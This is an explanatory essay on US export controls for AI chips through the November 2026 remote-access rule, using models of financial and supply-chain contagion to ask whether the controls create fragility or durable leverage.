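# Supply-chain contagion models and AI chip export controls: fragility or durable leverage?

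## AI chips, their supply chain and the export controls on them

An accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Huawei's Ascend. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports, mainly to China, of the most powerful accelerators and of the machines and memory needed to make them. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. These rules are called compute controls here. The controller is the state that restricts supply, alone or with allies, and the target is the state whose supply it restricts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules.

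An export ban works only if the buyer cannot easily get the product elsewhere. AI accelerators are a good candidate because several stages of their production have at most three suppliers worldwide, and sometimes only one.

### From design software to data centre

The Nvidia H200 went on sale in 2024 and later became the centre of an argument in Washington. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factory that could make it. Its engineers lay out the chip's 80 billion transistors with electronic design automation software. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA sell roughly three quarters of that software.

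The finished design goes onto a set of masks, patterned plates that each carry one layer of the circuit. A lithography machine uses light to print those patterns onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The H200's finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that print with it. ASML also sells older deep-ultraviolet machines, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan. Between printing steps, other machines deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. Most of these come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

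TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips. It took about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and estimates put its share of the most advanced chips as high as about 90 percent. Samsung and Intel are the only other firms whose technology is close. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, works without EUV machines. A wafer spends about three months in the factory, so a stoppage at TSMC would affect data centres only after a delay.

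The processor also needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. The H200 has six stacks, which together hold 141 gigabytes and deliver 4.8 terabytes of data a second. Three firms make nearly all the world's HBM. SK Hynix of South Korea had more than half the market in 2025, while Samsung and the American firm Micron shared most of the rest.

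TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon that connects them, a technique it sells as CoWoS. The stage with the least capacity limits the output of the whole chain, and it is not always the stage with the best-known machine. In 2023 and 2024, a shortage of CoWoS capacity held back Nvidia's output more than any shortage of wafers did.

The last step is assembly. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron fit eight H200s onto a board and build a server around it, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro resell the servers. The buyers are mostly cloud companies, which put thousands of servers in a data centre and either use the computing power or rent it out. A customer in another country can rent that power without having the chip.

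No single country controls the whole supply chain. The United States dominates chip design, design software and several kinds of equipment, but the EUV machines are Dutch, the factory is Taiwanese and most of the memory is Korean. Washington therefore has to either rely on allies to pass similar rules or apply its own laws to goods made abroad, and it has done both.

### A bakery as a supply network

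Economists model a chain like this as a supply network, in which firms, sectors or countries are nodes and the deliveries between them are links. For example, a mill and a bakery are nodes, and the mill's flour deliveries to the bakery are a link. If the mill burns down, the bakery runs out of flour and closes, and the café that buys its rolls has none to serve. When a failure at one node causes failures at others through the links between them, it is called a cascade, or contagion.

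How far a supply disruption spreads depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a buyer can switch between inputs or suppliers. The lower the elasticity, the more damage a cut-off does. Suppose butter becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to margarine, and a baker's ratio of margarine to butter rises by 20 percent. The elasticity is 20 divided by 10, or 2, and the baker can cope by switching. For yeast the elasticity is close to zero, because adding more flour won't make the dough rise.

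Fragility is the tendency of a supply network to lose far more output than the initial shock removed. For example, a bakery that is missing a few coins' worth of yeast can lose a day's bread. If only one shop sells yeast and the baker cannot replace it soon, the yeast is a chokepoint. It gives the shopkeeper leverage, which is the loss a supplier can impose by withholding supply. That loss limits what the supplier can demand, so the shopkeeper could insist on a higher price or free rolls, up to about the value of the bread at stake.

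The baker could get yeast without the shopkeeper in two ways. A friend could buy it in the next town and pass it on, which is rerouting. Or the baker could cultivate a sourdough starter, which takes a week or two and makes a different loaf but ends the need for the shop. The equivalent for a country's industry is domestic substitution. The durability of the shopkeeper's leverage is how long it lasts after the baker starts either one.

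### The controls from October 2022 to January 2026

BIS released the first broad rule on 7 October 2022 and published it on 13 October. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the rule targeted the sourcing, production and development of Chinese semiconductors and related equipment. It restricted both finished chips and the tools for making them. The rule covered a chip if it reached thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but slowed data exchange to just below the threshold.

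A year later BIS closed that gap with two rules issued in October 2023. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2023), they covered more types of chipmaking equipment, changed the parameters that decide whether a chip is restricted, and added measures against circumvention. The rules replaced the connection-speed test with a measure of processing power alone, total processing performance (TPP), and a second test for how much of it a chip packs into a given area. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit of 4,800. The 2023 rules also required a licence for a Chinese firm's subsidiary, even in a country that could otherwise buy freely.

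In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls further up the supply chain. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put new controls on chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, on HBM. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made entirely abroad, such as Korean memory stacks, if American technology went into making them. Friedman and O'Casey (2024) reported in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that a companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

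In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration tried to control AI chip exports worldwide through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule revised the existing chip controls and added a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Eighteen allies and partners could keep buying chips under an exception, and a second exception allowed small amounts of computing power to go to any country not under an arms embargo, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Most other countries would have needed licences. Industry and several partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the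 rule, but it left the text in place. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this caused confusion about which parts still applied.

In two further episodes in 2025, the US government tightened its controls and then eased them. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. In August the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In September BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule for a year in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension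 to 10 January 2027.

The largest relaxation came in January 2026. Until then BIS had presumed it would refuse any licence to send a chip like the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. The H200 fits under both limits, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. The rule addresses the scarcity of accelerators in the United States as well as the danger of exporting them. Under the text in the Federal Register, an applicant must state how many units it has shipped within the United States and certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order.

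### The rule of November 2026

All these rules controlled where chips went but did little to control who used them remotely. A Chinese company unable to buy an H200 could still rent one in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

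On 16 November 2026 BIS put an interim final rule on public display to stop this. The rule is titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, without the usual prior comment period.

The rule controls the hardware and does not define renting as an export. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that are linked to work as one. That is about 760 H200 chips, at 15,800 TPP each,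 or 95 servers. Large AI data centres hold tens of thousands of accelerators, so the exempt amount is small.

The control also covers changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers, re-exporting or transferring them later to serve Chinese tenants above the threshold requires a licence, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. The control does not cover HBM bought separately.

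Both law firms read the rule as applying based on where the customer is headquartered, wherever the data centre is. Some early coverage wrongly based it on the data centre's location. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described restrictions on data centres in embargoed countries. The law firms' reading makes the rule much broader and fits its stated purpose, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to arrangements involving data centres in third countries.

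A second part of the rule, which does depend on location, now requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Sales there to companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet certain conditions and the exporter reports them. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several broader groups of countries and makes it harder for foundries and packaging firms to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted one. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

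BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the affected companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Johnson said the 90 days applied to pending chip sales, but Morrison Foerster says they apply to existing services. Shipments already in transit had a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

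### Bills before Congress

Many members of Congress want export limits that a president cannot relax by changing licensing policy. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that in July 2026 they moved to attach three measures on exports to China to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report carried in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. The main bill of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

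The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, so it matters most to ASML and the Dutch government. It was still pending in early December, when Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) listed it among forthcoming legislation in *No Red Flags*. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might be delayed. If so, Congress would tighten the rules on chips while leaving those on chipmaking equipment roughly unchanged.

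### Denying a capability and holding a threat in reserve

The history so far looks erratic partly because compute controls serve two conflicting aims. One is denial. In a later notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was blunter in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". For someone with this aim, no Chinese concession would be worth reopening sales. The controls succeed if Chinese developers have less computing power than they would without them, for as long as that matters.

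The other aim is bargaining. The controller wants something in return, and the restriction is most useful before the controller applies it. The suspended Affiliates Rule fits this pattern well. It is published and ready for use, and when the one-year pause ran out in November 2026, BIS extended the pause by two months without enforcing or withdrawing the rule. For a threat to work, the target must believe that the controller will cut supply if refused and will keep supplying if satisfied. A policy of pure denial offers no promise of continued supply. The January 2026 opening for the H200 does not fit either aim neatly, since it gives China computing power that a strict denial policy would withhold, but still requires a licence for every sale, which Washington can refuse.

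What counts as evidence of success depends on whether the controls are meant to deny China chips or to preserve long-term bargaining power. Suppose China builds a good accelerator of its own in five years. A government pursuing denial might still call the policy a success if those five years were the ones that mattered, but one hoping to bargain for decades would have lost its best source of leverage. It may even have hastened that loss, because a buyer who has seen supply cut once has a reason to look for alternatives before it happens again.

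Both aims depend on accelerators and the tools used to make them being hard to replace, and on the harm falling mostly on the target. Neither is certain. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the controls. China's government objects that the controls endanger global supply chains. That complaint is self-interested, but it could be correct, because an H200 passes through many countries and few firms operate at each stage of its production.

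An export control could weaken its target for a long time, which would be durable leverage, or mainly make everyone's supply less reliable, which would be fragility. A single control can do some of both. Telling the two effects apart requires tracing what happens in a network after one supplier stops delivering. Economists developed much of the method for this by studying banks.

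## What models of bank failure say about supply networks

Banks lend to one another, so when one fails, another may be unable to pay its own debts. Economists have modelled this since about 2000, and other researchers later applied the same ideas to the supply of goods, where only some of them hold. The original models apply directly to AI data centres, because the companies behind them borrow heavily to pay for buildings and chips.

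### How an unpaid debt spreads

In 2001 Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published a rule for working out who gets paid when some banks in a network cannot pay in full. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

payment = min(total debts, own assets + payments received from other banks)

A bank that cannot pay its debts in full pays all its creditors the same fraction of what they are owed, and its shareholders get nothing. The review *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) explains that all debts fall due at the same moment.

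Suppose bank A owes bank B 10 but has only 4. B has 1 of its own and owes bank C 8. A pays B 4, which gives B 5, and B pays all of it to C. C receives 62.5 percent of what it is owed. If A had paid in full, B would have had 11, paid C its 8 and kept 3 as equity for its shareholders. That equity absorbs half of the 6 that A failed to pay, and C loses the other half.

Real banks often owe money in circles, so A's payment may depend on C's. Eisenberg and Noe devised the fictitious default algorithm to handle this, and *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) also describes it. The algorithm starts with every bank paying in full, finds the banks that could not, recalculates all the payments and repeats until no new bank falls short. In the example, the first pass finds only A, because B is still assumed to receive 10. The next pass finds B, which fails only because A did.

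So far, the network has not added to the loss. A was short by 6, and B's shareholders and C together lose 6. In practice, bankruptcy wastes money on legal fees and hurried sales. L.C.G. Rogers and Luitgard Veraart added these costs to the model in 2013, an extension that *Computation of systemic risk measures* (2019) calls important. If each failed bank loses 20 percent of what it has, A pays 3.2, B pays 3.36, and C receives only 42 percent of what it is due. The combined loss of B's shareholders and C rises to 7.64, more than A's shortfall of 6, so the network has become more fragile.

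### The same chain with goods

Now suppose A owes B ten drums of a chemical, which B turns into eight batches of a coating for C. A delivers only four drums. B can't make the coating without the chemical, so it makes 40 percent of the batches, and C gets 40 percent of its order. B's equity doesn't help unless B can find the chemical elsewhere.

Equity can absorb a financial loss from any source because dollars are interchangeable, but only a stock of the missing input or a substitute for it can cover a shortage of goods. Stocks also run out, because an export ban cuts deliveries every week until the government lifts it, whereas a borrower defaults once. If B needs ten drums every week and only four arrive, a reserve of 12 drums keeps it at full output for two weeks.

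A supply network is also harder to rescue than a bank, because a central bank can create money and lend it overnight, while nobody can build a lithography machine that quickly. How much output a firm loses depends on how it combines its inputs, which production-network models describe in detail.

A supplier that is short of goods can choose which customers to serve, whereas the Eisenberg–Noe rule requires a failing bank to treat its creditors equally. A government can also make that choice for the supplier. Under the January 2026 licensing policy, for example, Nvidia may sell H200s to China only if this does not delay American orders. A government that controls exports can therefore direct a shortage at its target, at least at first.

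Shortages also spread in more than one direction, whereas losses on a debt pass from borrower to lender. A customer that can't get one input makes less and orders less from its other suppliers, so the damage spreads back up the chain. Hur and Samtani (2026), in *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, argue that financial stress in the chip industry moves both ways, with a delay. They point out that demand for AI chips first strained chip factories and packaging, and that within two to three years the constraint had moved to memory.

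A forecasting model was trained on a network of 15,186 companies and tested on 116 semiconductor firms. One quarter ahead, its average error in predicting changes in revenue was 23.6 percent lower than that of the best rival model. Its advantage in predicting profitability was larger at two quarters than at one, which is consistent with effects taking time to spread between firms. This is weak evidence of contagion, because the test covered only six quarters, all during the AI boom, and a better forecast does not prove that one firm's trouble caused another's.

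### When more links help and when they hurt

*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia, 2010) models a harsher cascade, in which a bank fails once its losses exceed its equity, and its lenders then recover nothing. A bank whose losses stay below that threshold passes none of them on.

In Gai and Kapadia's main example, loans to other banks make up 20 percent of a bank's assets and equity is worth 4 percent. A bank that lends equally to four others loses 5 percent of its assets if one of them fails, which is more than its equity, so it fails too. A bank that lends equally to six others loses 3.3 percent and survives one failure, but not two. Gai and Kapadia simulated many random networks and found that adding links at first made a widespread cascade more likely, because a failure could reach more banks. Adding still more links made it less likely, because each loan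 was smaller. But when a cascade started in a well-connected network, it could bring down almost every bank.

Economists had disagreed about whether dense links between banks were good or bad. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2013) sets out both views: more links limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower, but they also help distress spread like an epidemic. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, in a 2015 paper of the same title, showed that either view can be right, depending on the size of the shock. In their model, dense links spread a small loss thinly, but they transmit the loss to every bank once it exceeds what all the banks together can absorb.

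Five banks are enough to show this. Each can lose 2 before it fails, and one of them suffers a loss from outside. Suppose the banks owe one another large amounts and depositors are repaid first, so the loss falls on other banks before it reaches depositors. The table gives the number of banks that fail.

| Initial loss | Each bank owes only the next, in a ring | Every bank owes every other | The bank has links to one partner only |
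|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose five banks can each absorb a loss of 2. If they are linked in a ring and the first bank loses 9, it absorbs 2 and passes 7 to its only creditor, which absorbs 2 and passes on 5. The first four banks fail, and the fifth survives because only 1 of the loss reaches it. If every bank owes every other, the first bank's four creditors lose 1.75 each and all survive. A loss of 14 exceeds the 10 that the five banks can absorb together, and all five fail in either network. If the banks are instead split into a pair and a group of three with no links between them, a loss of 14 in the pair leaves the other three standing.

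For goods, this result holds among suppliers of the same product. If the smallest of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory had a fire, its customers might be able to replace the lost supply from the other two. If SK Hynix, the largest, stopped production, the other two could hardly replace its output. All buyers, including those that had never bought from SK Hynix, would then compete for the remaining supply.

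The result does not hold when suppliers provide different products. A bank that lends to ten borrowers instead of one has spread its risk, but a factory that needs ten different inputs must stop if any one of them runs out. If each input has an independent 1 percent chance of running out in a given month, the chance that at least one runs out is 9.6 percent. An AI accelerator needs design software, EUV machines, a leading-edge factory, memory and packaging, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

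### Borrowed money behind AI hardware

When a data centre's customer stops paying, the loss is financial, so the banking models apply without changes. In a typical Southeast Asian chain, a Chinese tenant such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, pays a neocloud (a company that buys accelerators and rents out their computing power). The neocloud pays the owner of the building, and both repay their lenders.

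The lenders further along are at risk if Washington stops the neocloud from serving ByteDance, even if ByteDance is willing to pay. The tenant's finances are not necessarily the weak point, since ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion in September 2026 after banks offered more than $30 billion (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year*).

The French bank Natixis estimates that syndicated loans, which several lenders share, for Southeast Asian data centres have come to $48 billion since 2023, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Natixis put loans to projects with Chinese owners and tenants at $3.6 billion, or 7.5 percent of that total. The data firm Dealogic counted $36.9 billion raised for data centres across Asia-Pacific between January and 2 December 2026, 45 percent more than in 2025. Bloomberg's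 figure for Asia-Pacific companies since 2023, reported in The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'* (2026), is about $49 billion. Dealogic's figures imply more than that for 2025 and 2026 alone, so the two firms must be counting different things.

Single borrowers account for a large part of this. In October the Singapore developer DayOne doubled its financing for data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor by raising another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) from seven banks (Hsiao 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

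Chip suppliers also finance their own customers. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) maps links among semiconductor firms from the firms' web pages. Less than half were supply links, and the rest were partnerships and ownership. One example the paper gives of overlapping links that raise concern about systemic risk is Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a major customer, to finance purchases of Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia would lose sales and part of its investment at the same time, and the investment loss would reduce the equity available to absorb the lost sales.

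Nvidia has also offered guarantees to some of its customers' lenders, AsiaOne reports. One beneficiary is Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud that Nvidia is developing with Nokia and the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. For six years, Nvidia would buy up to 100 megawatts of computing capacity that Zankore cannot sell, according to Faisal (2026), in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*.

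Such a guarantee works well if one neocloud loses its tenants, but an export rule can take tenants from many neoclouds in the same month. Nvidia would have to honour many guarantees just as the same companies bought less from it. Nvidia could probably afford one contract the size of Zankore's. Whether the guarantees could do it serious harm depends on how much it has promised in total.

### Lenders after the November 2026 rule

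Lenders had begun to react before the rule took effect on 19 November. By 18 November, banks had paused a $480 million ByteDance-linked chip loan to Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore (*Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance*, The Business Times, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting that this was one of four loans, together worth $7.8 billion, that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders.

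The largest of the four was a loan of up to $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause that could let them declare a default if Bridge broke American export rules, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said at the time that their terms had not changed. One bank declined to join a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data centre serves Alibaba. The fourth was probably a $300 million loan for a data centre in Thailand, since its size fits the total. A private credit fund withdrew from that loan, according to 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026).

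Zankore's loan of up to $3.1 billion has also stalled. Five banks underwrote it and planned to sell parts to other lenders. In the terms used by Acemoglu and colleagues, they wanted more links so that each lender would bear a smaller loss. Without buyers, the five banks' commitments average about $620 million. They have not lost anything yet, because Zankore has not drawn on the loan. The rule is not the only cause of the delay, since the sale had already missed its end-of-October target and the terms of Nvidia's guarantee were unfinished.

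AsiaOne also reports a case in South Korea, where PaleBlueDot, a Californian neocloud, wants about $600 million for a site that would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Lenders are asking whether it needs a licence. With this loan and Zankore's, the loans in doubt total up to $11.5 billion, or about 31 percent of what Dealogic counted for the whole region in 2026. The reports describe delays and withdrawals, not missed payments. The Eisenberg–Noe rule deals only with existing debts, so it does not cover the caution about new lending that has spread so far.

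Existing debts could still cause trouble. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that an operator could lose a major customer and still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest. Those costs would add to the original loss, much as bankruptcy costs do in Rogers and Veraart's model. Nanos and colleagues report that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. In Gai and Kapadia's model, forced sales weaken other banks by pushing down the price of similar assets. Accelerators are scarce, though, so sellers may find buyers elsewhere at a good price if they can get permission to move the chips.

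Companies have cut contracts and deliveries as well as credit. The largest cancellation came before the November rule. Under pressure from Washington, Oracle dropped a $7 billion contract to lease Tencent about 100,000 AI chips, the Financial Times reported (Stan, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*, 2026). After the rule, DayOne began ending its contracts for 18 megawatts with Speedmatrix (Free Malaysia Today, *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*, 2026). Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over alleged chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. DayOne acted after Washington put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist (Malaysiakini, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, 2026), so the rule alone does not explain its decision.

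Some suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. The rule exempts small amounts of computing power, but sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds that they will not supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Such a halt would also hurt customers there who have no Chinese tenants.

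Not everyone has pulled back. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that the British cloud company Nscale has agreements worth about $3 billion with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and was facing a review under the new rule. Bankers told Reuters that lending to Asian data centres could still be lucrative with the right borrowers.

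Private caution makes the controls more effective in the short run, because banks and suppliers check tenants whom BIS might never investigate. It also makes the controls harder to reverse. In Faisal's account of the frozen loans, analysts at the rating agency S&P expected lenders and operators to stay cautious even if Washington withdrew the rule the next day. This is a drawback for a government that wants to bargain, because it cannot promise that the banks will resume lending if it lifts a restriction.

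## How the loss of one input stops production further down the chain

When deliveries of goods stop, rather than payments, the loss depends heavily on how long buyers have had to adjust. The best-known result on the subject applies only after buyers have finished adjusting.

### What an input costs and what depends on it

That result is Hulten's theorem, which the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It concerns a small change in an industry's productivity, meaning how much it makes from given resources:

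percentage change in GDP = percentage change in productivity × (spending on the product ÷ GDP)

Suppose a country spends 1 percent of its GDP on flour, and its mills become 10 percent less productive. To make the same amount of flour, it must put about 10 percent more labour and grain into milling, which costs about 0.1 percent of GDP. What bakers make from the flour doesn't enter the calculation. The theorem is an approximation for small changes, and the loss is smaller if another producer can supply the same product at the same price.

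Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, mocked this way of counting in a 2013 speech. He imagined economists explaining after a power failure that electricity was only 4 percent of the economy, so losing 80 percent of the supply could reduce output by no more than about 3 percent. He said that without electricity "there wasn't really going to be much economy".

Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, reconcile the two views with a model in which Hulten's theorem holds in the long run but disruptions do much more damage in the short run. They use the example of integrated circuits, a market worth about $500 billion. Goods worth about $5 trillion need those circuits at some stage of production. In the long run, a 5 percent fall in productivity costs 5 percent of world spending on circuits, or $25 billion. In the short run, a 5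 percent shortage of circuits stops production of 5 percent of the goods that need them, or $250 billion.

These are annual rates, so the total damage depends on how long the short run lasts. If it lasted three months and the economy then adjusted completely, the first year's loss would be about $81 billion, with more than three quarters of it in those three months. A government that uses export controls to bargain therefore has most of its leverage at the start of a cut-off.

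The multiple here is ten because the goods are worth ten times as much as the circuits. It tends to be higher for inputs near the start of a chain, which are cheap and go into many products. Design software would have a higher multiple than a finished accelerator, whose price includes the cost of all the inputs before it.

### How a shortage moves down the chain

Elliott and Jackson distinguish four periods by what firms can change after a shock.

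| Period | Suppliers and prices | Where people work | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Medium run | Flexible | Fixed | Fixed |
| Long run | Flexible | Flexible | Fixed |
| Very long run | Flexible | Flexible | Flexible |

For the short run they give a procedure that anyone with a map of the supply network could follow. It starts from normal deliveries and cuts the output of the producers that the shock hit. Each of their customers receives the same percentage less. A customer's output then falls to what its scarcest input allows:

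output = normal output × the smallest share of any input that still arrives

A supply-chain contagion model can assume that a firm short of an essential input cuts its output by the same percentage and passes that cut on to its customers. The calculation repeats until no firm's output changes. Suppose an accelerator maker buys 60 percent of its high-bandwidth memory from one firm and 40 percent from another. If the first firm loses half its output, the accelerator maker gets 70 percent of its usual memory and makes 70 percent of its usual accelerators.

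Buying from two firms protected the accelerator maker from part of the loss, but a loop in the network can remove that protection. Suppose a chip factory gets half of a component from firm A and half from firm B, and B's machines need the factory's chips. If A's output falls 10 percent, the factory's output at first falls 5 percent. B then receives 5 percent fewer chips and delivers 5 percent less, which takes the factory's loss to 7.5 percent. The next round takes it to 8.75 percent, and the loss approaches 10 percent, the same as if the factory had bought everything from A.

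The short-run loss is at most the percentage cut in the input multiplied by the value of all the final goods that depend on it. Elliott and Jackson prove that the loss reaches this maximum if the shock hits every producer of the input and all producers of any given good further down the chain use the same set of inputs. The loss also reaches the maximum if the affected part of the network has no loops and every path from its raw materials to its final goods passes through a producer that the shock hit.

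The first condition is common in the chip industry. A stoppage at ASML, for example, would affect the entire supply of EUV machines. Elliott and Jackson expect such concentration wherever transport is cheap, because production then moves to where costs are lowest. Disruptions become rarer because fewer places can fail, but each one does more damage. The second condition holds less often. SMIC makes chips without EUV machines, so withholding those machines from China raises the cost and limits the quality of Chinese chips without stopping their production.

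An export control directs the shortage at its target, so the rule of equal percentage cuts does not describe it. If Chinese firms bought 20 percent of an input and a ban stopped those sales, the firms could lose all their output while other buyers had more of the input than before. Elliott and Jackson allow for such selective cuts when they measure one country's power over another.

The model also assumes that producers use up their inputs, as a bakery uses flour. HBM fits this assumption because each new accelerator needs its own stacks, but accelerators and lithography machines don't, because they last for years. If a cloud company owns 100,000 accelerators and plans to add 50,000 this year, losing 20 percent of the new ones leaves it with 140,000 instead of 150,000, or about 7 percent less computing power. A cut in HBM supply reduces chip production within months, whereas a cut in accelerator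 supply weakens the target gradually, as its old machines age and its rivals add new ones, and the damage can grow until the target finds a replacement.

Elliott and Jackson argue that a common way of modelling the short run, assuming a low elasticity of substitution, misses most of the damage from a disruption. They imagine a pandemic that stops production of an input for a quarter of the year. A standard model treats this as a fall in productivity, so producers make up much of the shortfall by using more labour, at a higher cost. In a real lockdown, producers can't add labour, so up to a quarter of the year's output of every dependent product is lost while workers further down the chain sit idle. An export ban resembles the lockdown because a Chinese firm can't get a licence by offering Nvidia more money.

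### When prices start to move

In the medium run, workers stay where they are but scarce inputs go to whoever will pay most. Elliott and Jackson illustrate this with the chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic. At first, carmakers and makers of cheap toys both ran short of chips. If prices had been flexible, the carmakers could have outbid the toymakers.

Losses can be much larger in the short run, before supplies are reallocated, than in the medium run. Suppose 50 chips go into 50 cars worth $20,000 each, and another 50 go into 50 toys worth $20 each. If 20 percent of the chips fail to arrive and both industries lose the same share, the world loses ten cars and ten toys, worth $200,200. If the toymakers absorb the whole shortage, the world loses 20 toys, worth $400. Elliott and Jackson show that the ratio between the short-run and medium-run losses has no upper limit. But if all the users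 make the same thing, reallocation doesn't reduce the loss. They say it is an open empirical question how quickly prices redirect supplies in practice.

Reallocation also happens inside a target country. If a control stops half of its supply of accelerators, the remaining half can go to the developers that value them most, and the shortage falls on less important uses. The target's government can speed up this reallocation by directing the chips itself. A partial cut-off may therefore do little to slow the leading AI developers, even if the overall shortage is large.

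### Hurricanes, blizzards and an earthquake

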